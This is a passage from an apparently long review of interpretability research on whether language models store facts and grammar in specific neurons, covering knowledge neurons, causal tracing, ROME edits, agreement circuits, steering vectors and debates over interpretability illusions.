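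The last step is supposed to remove neurons that respond to a prompt's wording or grammar instead of the fact. The search found an average of 4.1 neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers. Two facts about the same relation, such as two capitals, shared 1.2 neurons on average, while facts about different relations shared almost none.

When Dai and colleagues set a fact's neurons to zero, the probability of the right answer fell by 29% on average, and when they doubled the neurons' activations, it rose by 31%. When they instead picked the neurons with the highest activations, neither change made a difference of more than 2%. These percentages are relative, so zeroing a fact's neurons would typically reduce a probability of 60% to about 43%, and the answer could easily still be the model's first choice.

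They then edited the neurons' output weights to replace one answer with another. They subtracted the old answer's vector from each neuron's output vector and added eight times the new answer's vector. This changed the model's answer in 48.5% of cases and produced the intended answer in 34.4%. The same edit to random neurons changed 4.7% of answers and never produced the intended one.

To erase a whole relation, Dai and colleagues set the output weights of its 20 most common neurons to zero. Erasing places of birth raised the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts the answers) by 107% on that relation and by 1% on others. For work locations, the increases were 141% and 10%.

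### Two neurons for singular and plural

If the thesis describes something special about facts, the same search shouldn't work equally well on grammar. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this on agreement between determiners and nouns in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* Their main test used BERT and sentences like "Carl cures those horses", where "that" would be wrong. They placed each of 283 determiner-noun combinations in 1,000 sentences and searched for the neurons that supported the right determiner.

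The search selected neuron 1094 in layer 9 for every combination with "these" or "those", and for none with "this" or "that". It selected neuron 2096 in layer 10 for at least three-quarters of the combinations with each singular determiner, and for none with the plural ones.

Setting the plural neuron to zero made all the plural determiners less likely, including "two", "several" and "various", which were not used in the search. Most singular determiners became more likely. Suppressing the singular neuron had a weaker, roughly opposite effect.

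However, the plural neuron doesn't follow the grammatical rule exactly. Suppressing it also made "scattered" significantly less likely. "Scattered" appears mostly with plural nouns but doesn't require one, as in "scattered rioting". The probabilities of "single", "unique" and "sole" also shifted, though by less. The neuron seems to reflect which words tend to occur with plural nouns, not only which words the grammar requires.

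#### Large shifts, few reversals

Editing the neurons made "this" about 4.2 times as likely and "these" less than half as likely. Together, these changes move the log ratio of the two words by about 2.2. But BERT usually prefers the right determiner by more than that, so its choice rarely changed:

| Sentences | Example | Right choice before | Right choice after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regular noun | those horses | 100% | 94.8% |
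| Irregular noun | those oases | 99.5% | 96.9% |
| Adjective and regular noun | these gray books | 97.1% | 94.4% |
| Adjective and irregular noun | that purple octopus | 97.4% | 95.4% |

The edit overturned at most 5.2% of the choices. Knowledge neuron edits are also unreliable on facts. Niu and colleagues cite tests on the CounterFact collection by Yunzhi Yao and colleagues (2023), in which such edits produced the new answer 48% of the time in one model and 2% in another. Niu and colleagues take the low success rates as evidence that the neurons contain a lot of information about grammatical number, but that the rest of the model determines the final choice.

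### Do facts and grammar occupy the same layers?

Niu and colleagues found that the neurons for grammar and the neurons for facts are both mostly in BERT's top layers, and they suggest that the same mechanism may handle both kinds of information. Other researchers had argued that BERT handles grammar in its lower layers and meaning in its higher ones.

The layers are weak evidence for that conclusion. The search only examines neurons at the blank, where BERT predicts the missing word, and it gives high scores to neurons that raise one word's probability. Neurons in the top layers are well placed to do this, whether the word depends on a fact or a rule, so the search could be finding the last step of two quite different computations. The comparison is also about how facts and grammar are distributed over neurons and layers, so it doesn't show that any individual neuron serves both.

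Niu and colleagues also measured how consistent the scores are across prompts. If every prompt gives the same pattern of scores over the neurons, the measure is 1, and if the patterns have nothing in common, it is 0. These are the ranges for determiner-noun agreement and for the factual relations:

| Model | Agreement | Facts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 0.55 to 0.67 | 0.21 to 0.87 |
| GPT-2 | 0.15 to 0.24 | 0.27 to 0.76 |
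| LLaMA-2 7B | 0.24 to 0.48 | 0.16 to 0.80 |

In BERT and LLaMA-2, the consistency scores for agreement fall within the range for facts. In GPT-2, every kind of agreement scores lower than even the least consistent factual relation. This may be because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so the missing word in the test has to be the noun instead of the determiner. Still, the similarity between facts and grammar is clearest in BERT, the source of the main results.

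#### Causal tracing on agreement

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to argue that GPT-2 XL recalls a fact in two stages. MLP layers in the middle of the model retrieve it at the subject's last token (the early site), and attention later copies it to the end of the prompt (the late site). When Niu and colleagues traced grammatical agreement in the same model, they couldn't clearly distinguish the two sites. The stages weren't cleanly divided on some factual prompts either, since MLP layers had an effect at both sites.

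In the averages for subject-verb agreement, however, attention had its strongest effect around layer 25 of 48, and MLP layers had theirs later, between layers 30 and 35. This roughly matches the circuits in Gemma 2B and pythia-1b, where an attention head carries the subject's number to the end of the prompt and MLP neurons then determine the verb form. Agreement may therefore involve a different order of steps from factual recall, which is some evidence against a single mechanism for facts and grammar.

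The traces for determiners and nouns are harder to interpret. For one prompt, "Rebecca was criticizing these good", the experimenters measured the probability of "documentaries". It stayed between about 0.00005 and 0.00006 whatever they restored, because many other plural nouns could also follow. The difference between the probabilities of "documentaries" and "documentary" would have been a better measure.

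### Editing a verb with ROME

Niu and colleagues also used ROME to edit GPT-2 XL so that it continued "The authors near the taxi drivers" with "is" instead of "are". The edited model also continued "The authors near the dancers" with "is", but it still continued "The pilots near the dancers" with "are". They conclude that ROME changed an association between particular words, not the model's knowledge of agreement.

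The conclusion about ROME is right, but the result is weak evidence of how the model normally handles agreement. ROME calculates its key from the subject, here "The authors", and is designed to leave other keys unaffected. An edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris isn't supposed to move the Eiffel Tower too. By the same standard, an edit to "The authors" succeeds if it doesn't affect "The pilots".

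A model can have a general number signal even if an edit to one noun doesn't affect it. Schiffman's reflection of an axis, described earlier, changed agreement for many subjects in running text, in GPT-2 Large and other models. ROME changes what the model retrieves for one noun, while the reflection acts on a signal shared by all subjects.

### Does an edited fact behave like knowledge?

Niu and colleagues' other tests are harder to explain away. If a model really knew that Canada's capital was Rome, it should also complete "Rome is the capital of" with "Canada". If it knew that Anaxagoras worked in linguistics, it should call him a linguist. They used ROME to make edits of both kinds and checked whether the new answer had become more likely than the old one:

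| Edit | Follow-up question | GPT-2 XL: edited prompt | GPT-2 XL: follow-up | LLaMA-2: edited prompt | LLaMA-2: follow-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The capital of a country | Which country the new city is the capital of | 99.8% | 25% | 100% | 34% |
| The country a city is the capital of | What that country's capital is | 96.4% | 24% | 100% | 33% |
| A person's field of work | The person's occupation | 99.8% | 52% | 100% | 58% |

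Even a score of 25% may overstate what the edit achieved, because the unedited GPT-2 XL already gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in 22% of the CounterFact tests described earlier. The symmetry test is also ambiguous. Changing Canada's capital to Rome doesn't necessarily imply that Rome is no longer in Italy, so either country is a reasonable answer.

The synonym test doesn't have this problem. In another example, an edit made GPT-2 XL recommend a lawyer instead of a dentist for "my toothache", but the model still recommended a dentist for "my tooth pain". The two prompts mean the same thing, so the edit must have depended on the wording. Yunzhi Yao and colleagues found a similar weakness when they tested an edit's consequences. If an edit changes where someone studied from Trinity College to Harvard, the model's answer about the city should also change from Dublin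 to Boston. Edits passed such tests about 50% of the time, compared with 90% for simple paraphrases.

Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP layers store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. Such a pattern makes certain words more likely in certain contexts. It may look like a fact or a grammatical rule, but it doesn't apply everywhere the fact or rule should.

Their lists of neurons for LLaMA-2 contain a possible example that they don't discuss. The search selected neuron 5279 in layer 30 for singular nouns, as in "that grocery store", but also for plural verbs. Both usually lack the ending "-s", which marks plural nouns and singular verbs in English. The search did not select the neuron for singular nouns such as "mouse", whose plurals don't end in "-s". So this neuron may help determine whether the next word ends in "-s", and not represent grammatical number at all. Nobody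 has tested this directly.

### Too few neurons, or the wrong place?

If an edit has little effect, the information may be mostly elsewhere, or the edit may have changed too few of the neurons that carry it. Niu and colleagues favour the first explanation, but their experiment can't rule out the second. Their search adjusts its cutoff to return two to five neurons, so finding only a few isn't evidence that only a few matter. Dai and colleagues had already warned that facts spread over more neurons would need larger interventions.

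Suppressing a neuron is also a poor way to reverse a model's choice, because it usually does no more than remove the model's preference. Counting only reversed choices therefore misses much of the effect.

The larger agreement circuits in pythia-1b and Llama 3.1 8B had much stronger effects. Niu and colleagues found that suppressing the selected neurons had weaker effects in LLaMA-2 than in GPT-2, which they attribute to each neuron mattering less in a larger model.

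But the information isn't only in MLP neurons. A search confined to them would have missed the attention head that accounts for most of pythia-1b's agreement behaviour. So both explanations are partly right for agreement, because two neurons are too few and much of the behaviour depends on attention.

A successful edit does not show that the model's knowledge has changed. ROME changes a layer's entire output matrix, and the edited model almost always gives the new answer, but the edits often fail on synonyms. Changing more neurons can make an edit stronger without making it apply everywhere it should.

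### Different wordings, different neurons

The thesis also assumes that a fact has the same neurons however someone asks about it. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested this by searching separately for each wording. They then calculated a consistency score:

score = neurons found for at least two wordings / neurons found for any wording

If three wordings give the sets {A, B}, {B, C} and {D}, only B appears twice, so the score is 1/4.

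They classified facts with low scores as inconsistent. In Llama 3 8B, three search methods all put the same 77% of facts in this group, compared with 55% in LLaMA-2 7B and 42% in GPT-2. Even the facts classified as consistent averaged only 0.16 in Llama 3 with Dai and colleagues' scoring method, which means that about one neuron in six appeared for more than one wording. The original search hid this variation because its last step keeps only the neurons that most of the prompts share.

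To see whether the differences matter, Chen and colleagues erased facts from Llama 3 by setting the weights of the selected neurons to zero. The first three scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better:

| Facts | Neurons erased | Original wording | Other wordings | Unrelated questions | Rise in perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consistent | Those for one wording | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 4% |
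| Inconsistent | Those for one wording | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Consistent | Those for any wording | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 18% |
| Inconsistent | Those for any wording | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |

For inconsistent facts, erasing the neurons found for one wording hardly affected the other wordings. Erasing every neuron found for at least one wording affected them all, but it did far more damage to the rest of the model, so the edit wasn't minimal.

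Chen and colleagues propose replacing the original assumption with "query localisation", in which neurons are tied to a particular question and attention selects the ones used to answer it. An editing method that prioritises neurons found for several wordings of a question beat two alternatives by 8% and 9% at erasing facts from Llama 3.

Their results don't necessarily mean that the model stores a separate copy of the fact for each wording. If many neurons support the same answer, small changes in their scores could put different ones at the top of a short list. Even for the original wording, the erasures only scored about 0.3, which suggests that the list left out many relevant neurons. The neurons used for grammar can also change with wording, since pythia-1b's agreement circuit works much less well when an adverb comes before the verb.

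### Finding neurons for a topic

One reason that searches pick up irrelevant neurons is that some neurons help with almost every answer. Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025), in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, tried to remove them. They turned questions into multiple-choice ones, so that LLaMA-2 7B only had to produce a letter, and shuffled the options to keep the letter from giving the answer away. They then multiplied each neuron's attribution score by

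log [number of questions / (number of questions that selected the neuron + 1)]

A neuron that the search selects for five of the 552 questions gets a multiplier of 4.5, while one selected for 275 gets 0.7. The last step removed the neurons that still appeared most often, which mostly promoted option letters or words such as "and" and "the".

This left about 13 neurons per question on school subjects and 15 per question on a set of facts in six languages. On the school subjects, suppressing these neurons changed the probability of the right answer 5.6 times as much as it changed the probabilities of answers to unrelated questions. On the six-language set, the ratio was 36. The original knowledge neuron method, adapted to multiple choice, gave ratios of 1.0 and 1.8.

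Neurons for particular subjects, such as biology, were concentrated in the middle layers, while those for particular languages were spread more widely. The common-word neurons were mostly in the top layer. A neuron that matters for questions in French may have nothing to do with French grammar, so these locations don't establish where facts and grammar are held. The method also discards neurons that many questions share, so it would tend to remove any grammatical neurons that all of them use. Its success still gives some support to the thesis, since small sets of neurons can affect some answers much more than others.

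### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Some facts require several steps to recall, which makes it possible to ask what each neuron contributes. Arora and colleagues traced how Llama 3.1 8B answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The neuron described earlier, which can make the model name the state instead of its capital, was part of a larger circuit. For the Dallas question, relevance patching found 257 neurons with high scores, and Arora and colleagues selected 23 with especially clear descriptions and sorted them into six groups:

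| Group | Example of what its neurons respond to or promote |
| --- | --- |
| Capital | The word "capital" in several languages |
| State | Statehood |
| Dallas | Places in Texas |
| Texas | The state of Texas |
| Say a capital | The word "is" before the name of a state capital |
| Say Austin | Words ending in "un" |

They then multiplied each group's activations by a constant. This changed the model's top prediction for five of the six groups, all except "State". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states, so it removed the information about which state to use but not the information that the answer should be a capital.

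This supports a weaker version of the knowledge neuron thesis. Small groups of neurons do have specific roles in recalling a fact, but the answer depends on several groups in sequence, and some of them serve many facts. For example, the "say a capital" neuron isn't specific to Texas, and it resembles the neurons in pythia-1b that promote "are" after any plural subject. The 257 neurons can't be compared directly with the roughly 200 in Llama's agreement circuit, because Arora and colleagues found the 257 using an instruction-tuned version of Llama and a different cutoff.

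#### Neurons for a person or place

*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) provides the strongest evidence so far for single neurons in factual recall. Its method selects MLP neurons that respond consistently to different prompts about the same person, place or thing, rather than neurons that promote an answer. In all seven models tested, these "entity cells" were mostly in the early layers, not the top layers, where Dai and colleagues found their knowledge neurons.

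In Qwen2.5-7B, suppressing a single neuron tied to one entity removed the model's recall of facts about that entity but not about others. For most entities, activating a single neuron was enough to recover correct facts, even if the prompt didn't mention the entity. The evidence was less clear in other model families.

A neuron like this probably identifies the entity rather than storing facts about it, because later layers still have to select the fact that answers the question. Grammatical number seems to have a similar early stage. In pythia-1b, ten neurons respond to plural subjects long before other neurons determine the verb form. But these ten neurons detect a property that thousands of nouns share, rather than a particular entity.

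### Comparing facts and grammar directly

Even if a model processes facts and grammar in similar stages, it could use different components for each. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) compares the components directly in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Five of the tasks depend on the form of language, including subject-verb agreement and the plurals of made-up words. The other five depend on facts or reasoning, including naming a country's capital and keeping track of which object is in which box.

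The circuit for each task was the smallest set of top-ranked connections between attention heads and MLP layers that preserved at least 85% of the model's performance. The overlap between two circuits was the number of connections in both divided by the number in at least one. Two circuits with 100 connections each and 20 in common would have an overlap of 20/180, or 0.11.

That was also the typical overlap between a grammar circuit and a circuit for facts or reasoning. Pairs of circuits for facts or reasoning overlapped just as little, and pairs of grammar circuits overlapped only slightly more, with a median of 0.15. Almost all the overlaps were above chance. So most pairs of tasks mainly use different connections, but the models don't seem to have one region for grammar and another for facts.

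A second test separated grammar from facts and reasoning more clearly. Hanna and colleagues ran each circuit on the other tasks with everything outside it ablated. Grammar circuits did better on other grammar tasks than on facts and reasoning, and the circuits for facts and reasoning did better on each other's tasks than on grammar. The two results can both be true, because overlap counts every connection equally. Two circuits may share the few connections that contribute most to performance and differ in many minor ones. Overlap also depends on circuit size. The agreement circuit contained 0.7% of the model's connections on average and the largest circuit 3%, so their overlap couldn't have exceeded about 0.24 even if the larger one had contained all of the smaller.

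Because the study treats each MLP layer as a single component, it can't show whether two tasks use the same neurons within a layer. Kong and colleagues worked with neurons, and their Llama experiment, described earlier, separated a small group that mainly affects grammar from a larger one that mainly affects knowledge and reasoning. But few of the eight knowledge and reasoning tests measure only factual recall, since they also cover common sense and reading comprehension. The pattern was reversed on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Changing the grammar-related neurons raised errors there by 5 points, while changing the larger group raised them by 2.

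Comparing models of different sizes also provides some indirect evidence. *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (2025) reports that skill with grammar and word meaning levels off at moderate model sizes, while factual knowledge keeps growing. This would make equal sense if larger models used most of their extra neurons for facts, or if facts and grammar shared neurons but there were far more facts to learn.

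Even if facts and grammar mostly use different neurons, the parts of a model that handle grammar may also affect other behaviour. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) selected sparse autoencoder features associated with 13 kinds of grammatical error. Ablating them made ungrammatical sentences more likely, as expected, but in most cases it also changed the probability of correct sentences, often by a similar amount. An intervention on these features could therefore change much more than one grammatical rule, even without affecting the model's knowledge of facts.

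## Why can an intervention that works still point to the wrong place?

Researchers often test a claim about where a model stores a fact by editing the model there. For example, they might edit one layer to make the model output Paris as the Space Needle's location. A successful edit is good evidence that the layer stored the original location only if editing other layers wouldn't have worked just as well.

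### Editing where tracing finds little

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase and colleagues tested whether causal tracing finds the best place to edit. If it does, edits should work best in the layers with the largest tracing effects. For each of 652 facts that GPT-J recalls correctly, they ran causal tracing on the MLP layers, then used ROME to insert a false answer at nine different layers, one at a time.

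They scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability it achieved:

score = (P after − P before) / (1 − P before)

At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, facts with larger tracing effects had slightly lower scores (correlation −0.13). In most layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in the scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

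These figures are a harsh test of tracing. The average score was above 96% in every layer except the last, so most of the variance must come from the difference between the last layer and the others, which left little for tracing to explain.

The team's other experiments don't have this problem. Causal tracing gets the model to give the right answer despite a noisy prompt, while ROME gets it to give a wrong answer to a clean prompt, so Hase and colleagues also tried edits closer to tracing. Some erased the fact or made the model more confident of it. Others inserted whatever answer the model gave to the noisy prompt, or trained the model to give the right answer despite the noise. They used ROME, MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning. On average, the choice of layer now explained only 58.5% of the variance, but the tracing results still explained at most 3.2 percentage points more. The link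 was clearest for fine-tuning on noisy prompts, the edit most like tracing.

#### Why edits work in other layers

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from others. Suppose that layers 4 to 8 each raise the logit of "Seattle" by 1 relative to "Paris". An edit that makes layer 12 raise "Paris" by 6 changes the answer without altering any of those five layers. But they note that one fact complicates this explanation. Later layers depend on receiving the right information from earlier ones, so it should matter where a fact enters the residual stream.

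They also argue that tracing finds the activations that carry a fact while the model processes a prompt, whereas editing finds the weights that can change the answer. On this view, tracing can correctly identify the activations and still not help in choosing a layer to edit.

#### Random attention heads

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a similar problem with attention heads. They started with an existing method that makes Alpaca-7B more truthful by steering 16 of its 1,024 heads. The method selects the heads whose activations best allow a probe to distinguish true answers from false ones, then adds a vector based on the difference between the average activations for true and false answers. Steering 16 random heads the same way worked much less well, which seems to show that the selected heads are special.

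However, the comparison was biased against the random heads. The steering vectors come from the same activations as the probes, so a head with a poor probe also tends to get a poor vector. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. With these edits, editing a random set often worked as well as editing the selected one, and about as well as fine-tuning the attention output weights in every layer.

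They then tested 24 random heads one at a time. Edits at five of them matched the fine-tuned model, and none of those five heads had high probe accuracy. Each edit wrote through a single head but could adjust its strength using the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer, so the edits were not fully confined to one head. Still, if edits at several unrelated heads work equally well, the success of any one edit is very weak evidence that truthfulness is located at that head.

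### Would better localisation help?

One reply is that the problem lies with causal tracing rather than with localisation in general. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue that methods which score components by their effect on the output tend to find the parts that extract a fact and format it as an answer. Editing those parts could leave the model able to recall the fact when asked a different kind of question.

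Guo and colleagues instead looked for the MLP layers that retrieve the fact, in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For facts about which sport an athlete plays, they trained probes at every layer and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest. For CounterFact, they used path patching to find the components that affect the answer directly, then the MLP layers that affect it through those components.

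They fine-tuned only the chosen components, and compared the results with fine-tuning equally large sets found by causal tracing or chosen at random. They also tested the edited models with multiple-choice questions, and retrained them on half of the original facts to see whether they recovered the other half. Edits to the retrieval layers did better on these tests and had fewer side effects. Edits based on causal tracing and similar methods often did no better than fine-tuning the whole model.

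This doesn't contradict the GPT-J results, because Guo and colleagues didn't test whether the tracing effect for a particular fact predicts where to edit it. But it suggests that the right location matters more for removing a fact thoroughly than for changing one answer.

#### A model with known storage locations

Neither study could check whether its locations were correct, because nobody knows which weights hold a fact learned in ordinary training. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) solved this problem by choosing the weights in advance. They continued training two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, on ordinary text mixed with personal details of invented people. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the weights in most of the network. Training examples about a person could change only the weights assigned to that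 person's group.

The team then tested methods for unlearning (removing particular information from a trained model). They scored every weight based on how the method had changed it, and calculated the probability that a weight assigned to the unwanted details scored higher than one that wasn't. A method that changes weights indiscriminately gets 0.5.

For email addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO was the most precise of the three existing methods, scoring 0.515. A comparison method that was given the right weights and changed only those scored 0.915. Yet judged by the model's answers, SimNPO removed the addresses almost as well as the comparison method.

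The difference showed up after Boglioni and colleagues trained the models to answer questions about other people and then prompted them repeatedly for the removed addresses. The model edited with the comparison method leaked the fewest addresses, but SimNPO resisted this attack equally well for numerical details.

The precision scores are low partly because of the experiment's design, since a method that selects whole layers can't match a random scatter of individual weights. Facts learned in ordinary training probably don't have such neat boundaries. But the experiment shows that a method can produce the right outputs while mostly changing the wrong weights, and that knowing the right weights can make the removal last longer. Boglioni and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Lee and colleagues, which found that targeting the weights chosen by localisation methods wasn't what made unlearning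 succeed.

### Values that no real prompt produces

An intervention can also work by giving a component an unnatural value. In the earlier agreement example, the gap had to fall by 5.3. Suppose a neuron's activation is always between 0 and 2, and each unit lowers the gap by 0.05. The neuron can normally change the gap by no more than 0.1, so it hardly matters for agreement. But setting its activation to 106 would make the model choose "is".

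Activations that are normal individually can also form an abnormal combination. If two neurons are always both at 1 or both at −1, patching only one of them to the opposite value produces a pair of activations that the later layers have never received.

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, measured how unnatural successful steering can be. They used function vectors, which are averaged attention outputs, to make Qwen put verbs into the past tense and Llama translate English words into Spanish. Each prompt contained examples of the task. One version gave the correct answers, and the other shuffled the answers among the examples so that they no longer demonstrated the task.

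The natural change is the difference between the activations on these two versions, at the last token and the layer where the steering vector is added. The vector was 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama.

The next table shows how far each intervention on the shuffled prompt raised the log probability of the right answer relative to an alternative. The scores are percentages of the increase from copying in the correct prompt's activations at the chosen layer and every later one:

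| Intervention at the last token | Qwen | Llama |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copy the activation at the chosen layer only | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Add the steering vector at its usual length | 54% | 82% |
| Add the steering vector at the length of the natural change | 0.7% | 1.7% |

The 100% baseline is generous because it copies activations in every later layer, including the last, which practically determines the answer. The failure of the single-layer patch shows that the steering vector wasn't working by recreating the natural activation. It doesn't show that this activation is irrelevant to the task, because the patch was at an early layer and later attention heads could still attend to the shuffled examples.

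Shih and colleagues also added vectors that had the same length as the steering vector but pointed in other directions. In Llama, none of them had more than 9% of the baseline effect. In Qwen, three had effects of 61% to 67%, more than the steering vector, and one of these was the vector for a different task. A random direction had an effect of 18%. So the effect depended on the particular direction in Llama, but in Qwen several other vectors of the same length could also produce it. The team studied only one task and one layer in each model, chosen because steering worked well there, so it's unclear how common this is.

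#### An edit that the model computes with

One intervention in the same paper did change a value the model was using. Shih and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. They then edited the activations at one written state to represent a different state, without changing the text.

After the edit, the model applied the next move to the edited state in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for equally restricted edits in random directions. When the researchers changed the next move, the prediction changed to match. An edit that only promoted a particular answer would have produced that answer whatever the next move was. This is therefore much stronger evidence than a changed answer alone, although the researchers had specifically trained the model to write down its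 state.

### Patches that use a normally inactive route

Even a patch of natural size can mislead if it changes only one direction inside a component. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that has one input, x, and three hidden neurons:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 2h₂ + h₃

The output always equals x, which reaches it through h₃. The first neuron also copies the input, but it does not affect the output. The second would affect the output, but it is always zero.

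Suppose we patch the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally, copying its value from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1. This raises both neurons by 2, so the activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the input had been 5. The patch works even though the network doesn't normally use either neuron, because it takes information about x from h₁ and changes the output through h₂.

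An MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but writes to only 768 residual stream coordinates, so its activations can vary in at least 2,304 independent directions without changing its output. A direction found by distributed alignment search (DAS) can use one of these directions to detect a property and a normally inactive direction to change the prediction.

#### The test in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues used DAS on GPT-2 small's task of choosing the right name. They looked for a direction that records which name came first, both in the residual stream after layer 8 and in that layer's MLP, which earlier experiments had found to contribute little. They then removed the part of each direction that the relevant later components can't read. The table shows how much of the logit difference between the two names each patch removed, and how often the wrong name became the model's prediction:

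| Patch | Difference removed | Prediction changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its unreadable part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its unreadable part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Patching the MLP direction removed almost half of the difference, but patching the entire MLP activation, which contains that direction, slightly increased it. Most of the MLP direction's effect also depended on the part of the direction that can't affect the output by itself. The residual stream direction had neither problem. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend searching in the residual stream, because everything earlier layers compute at a token has to pass through it.

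They suggest this explains why ROME works in so many layers. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, they closely approximated ROME's edits by intervening on one direction of the MLP's activations. When they removed the unreadable part of that direction, the edit scores fell below 0.001. ROME can apparently create a new route through a layer whether or not the layer held the original fact. This isn't a problem for someone who only wants the new answer, but a successful edit is little evidence of where the old one was.

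#### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defend DAS, which several of them had developed, in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that the test can reject a genuine direction. In the toy network, h₃ is the neuron that matters, but it also has an unreadable part, because raising h₃ by 2 and lowering h₂ by 1 leaves the output unchanged. They calculate that removing this part cuts the patch's effect to 20%, so the output is 1.8 instead of 5.

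This calculation depends on leaving the vector shorter than length 1 after removing its unreadable part, which shrinks the patch. Patching the full value along that direction instead, as Makelov and colleagues describe, gives the activations (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, so the genuine direction passes. The misleading direction also passes, because removing the unreadable part from either one leaves the same direction. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test works.

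Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to the GPT-2 results. The MLP direction changed only 4.2% of predictions, which they interpret as a failure to find anything rather than an illusion. They add that the share of a logit difference removed can be misleading, because lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as removing about half. Here, though, the logit difference averages about 3.5 before the patch, so removing 46.7% is a real shift of roughly 1.6.

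They also criticise a second experiment, on facts, in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction might only produce the one answer it was trained to produce. The experiment on names doesn't have this weakness, because its directions were tested on new names, objects, places and sentence templates.

The MLP result could also mean that the layer contains two genuine signals that normally cancel, and that the patch changes only one of them. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely, partly because they found equally effective directions after replacing the layer's weights with random ones. Cancellation is harder to dismiss for grammar, because the opposing agreement neurons in multilingual BERT almost cancel each other out.

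Much of the disagreement is about what the direction is for. It can push the model towards a different name, so it is somewhat useful for control. But the result from patching the whole layer is good evidence that the layer as a whole contributes little to the model's normal choice.

### Components that compensate for a missing one

Most of the problems so far make a component look more important than it is. Ablation can make one look less important than it is, because of backup components like the heads in GPT-2 small described earlier. Makelov and colleagues cite a 2023 study by McGrath and colleagues that also found backup behaviour in large language models.

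Suppose one head produces an agreement gap of 3, and a later head normally adds nothing but makes up 70% of any loss. Ablating the first head then reduces the gap by only 0.9.

A loss can also look small because the ablation removes opposition to the correct answer. In pythia-1b, three neurons at the last word support the correct verb and five oppose it. Both groups respond to the subject's number, so ablating the main attention head should weaken both. If the supporting neurons contributed 3 and the opposing ones −1, silencing them all would lower the gap by only 2. Both effects differ from simple redundancy, which can hide a component's importance even if nothing else in the network changes.

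To detect compensation, an experimenter can repeat the ablation while holding the later components at their original activations. In the example with two heads, this keeps the second head at zero, so the gap falls by the full 3. However, the resulting combination of activations is unnatural. The experimenter can also ablate both heads together.

The drop of 0.9 is the relevant result for someone who wants to delete the behaviour permanently, because the second head will still be there after the edit. But it is far too low as a measure of how much the first head normally contributes.

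### Several circuits can fit the same behaviour

A circuit that reproduces a behaviour perfectly may not be the only one that does. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied a network small enough to test every possible circuit. It had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits that each gave the right answer every time with the rest of the network removed.

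They then tried to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per circuit. For example, suppose a neuron adds up the two inputs, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. Its activations fit two interpretations, because the neuron detects whether at least one input is true if values above 0.5 count as true, and whether both are true if only values above 1.5 count.

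Starting from an algorithm didn't solve the problem. Méloux and colleagues took two algorithms for computing XOR and swapped activations between runs to find neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

As the networks' hidden layers grew from two to five neurons each, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, up to about four functions, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. A language model has to do far more than four things, but it also has far more components, so it's hard to predict which effect would be stronger.

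This study's standard for a circuit was lenient, because a circuit had to work alone but the full network didn't have to depend on it. Ablating each circuit in the full network would probably rule out some candidates. Choosing the smallest circuit wouldn't necessarily identify the right one, and Méloux and colleagues see little reason to reject a very different explanation just because it has one more component.

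They also point out that several explanations may be acceptable if the aim is only to predict or control the network. They see the dispute over DAS this way, since Wu and colleagues defend the method partly by arguing that its directions are useful for these purposes. Anyone who claims to have found the mechanism needs a stricter standard.

### Checks

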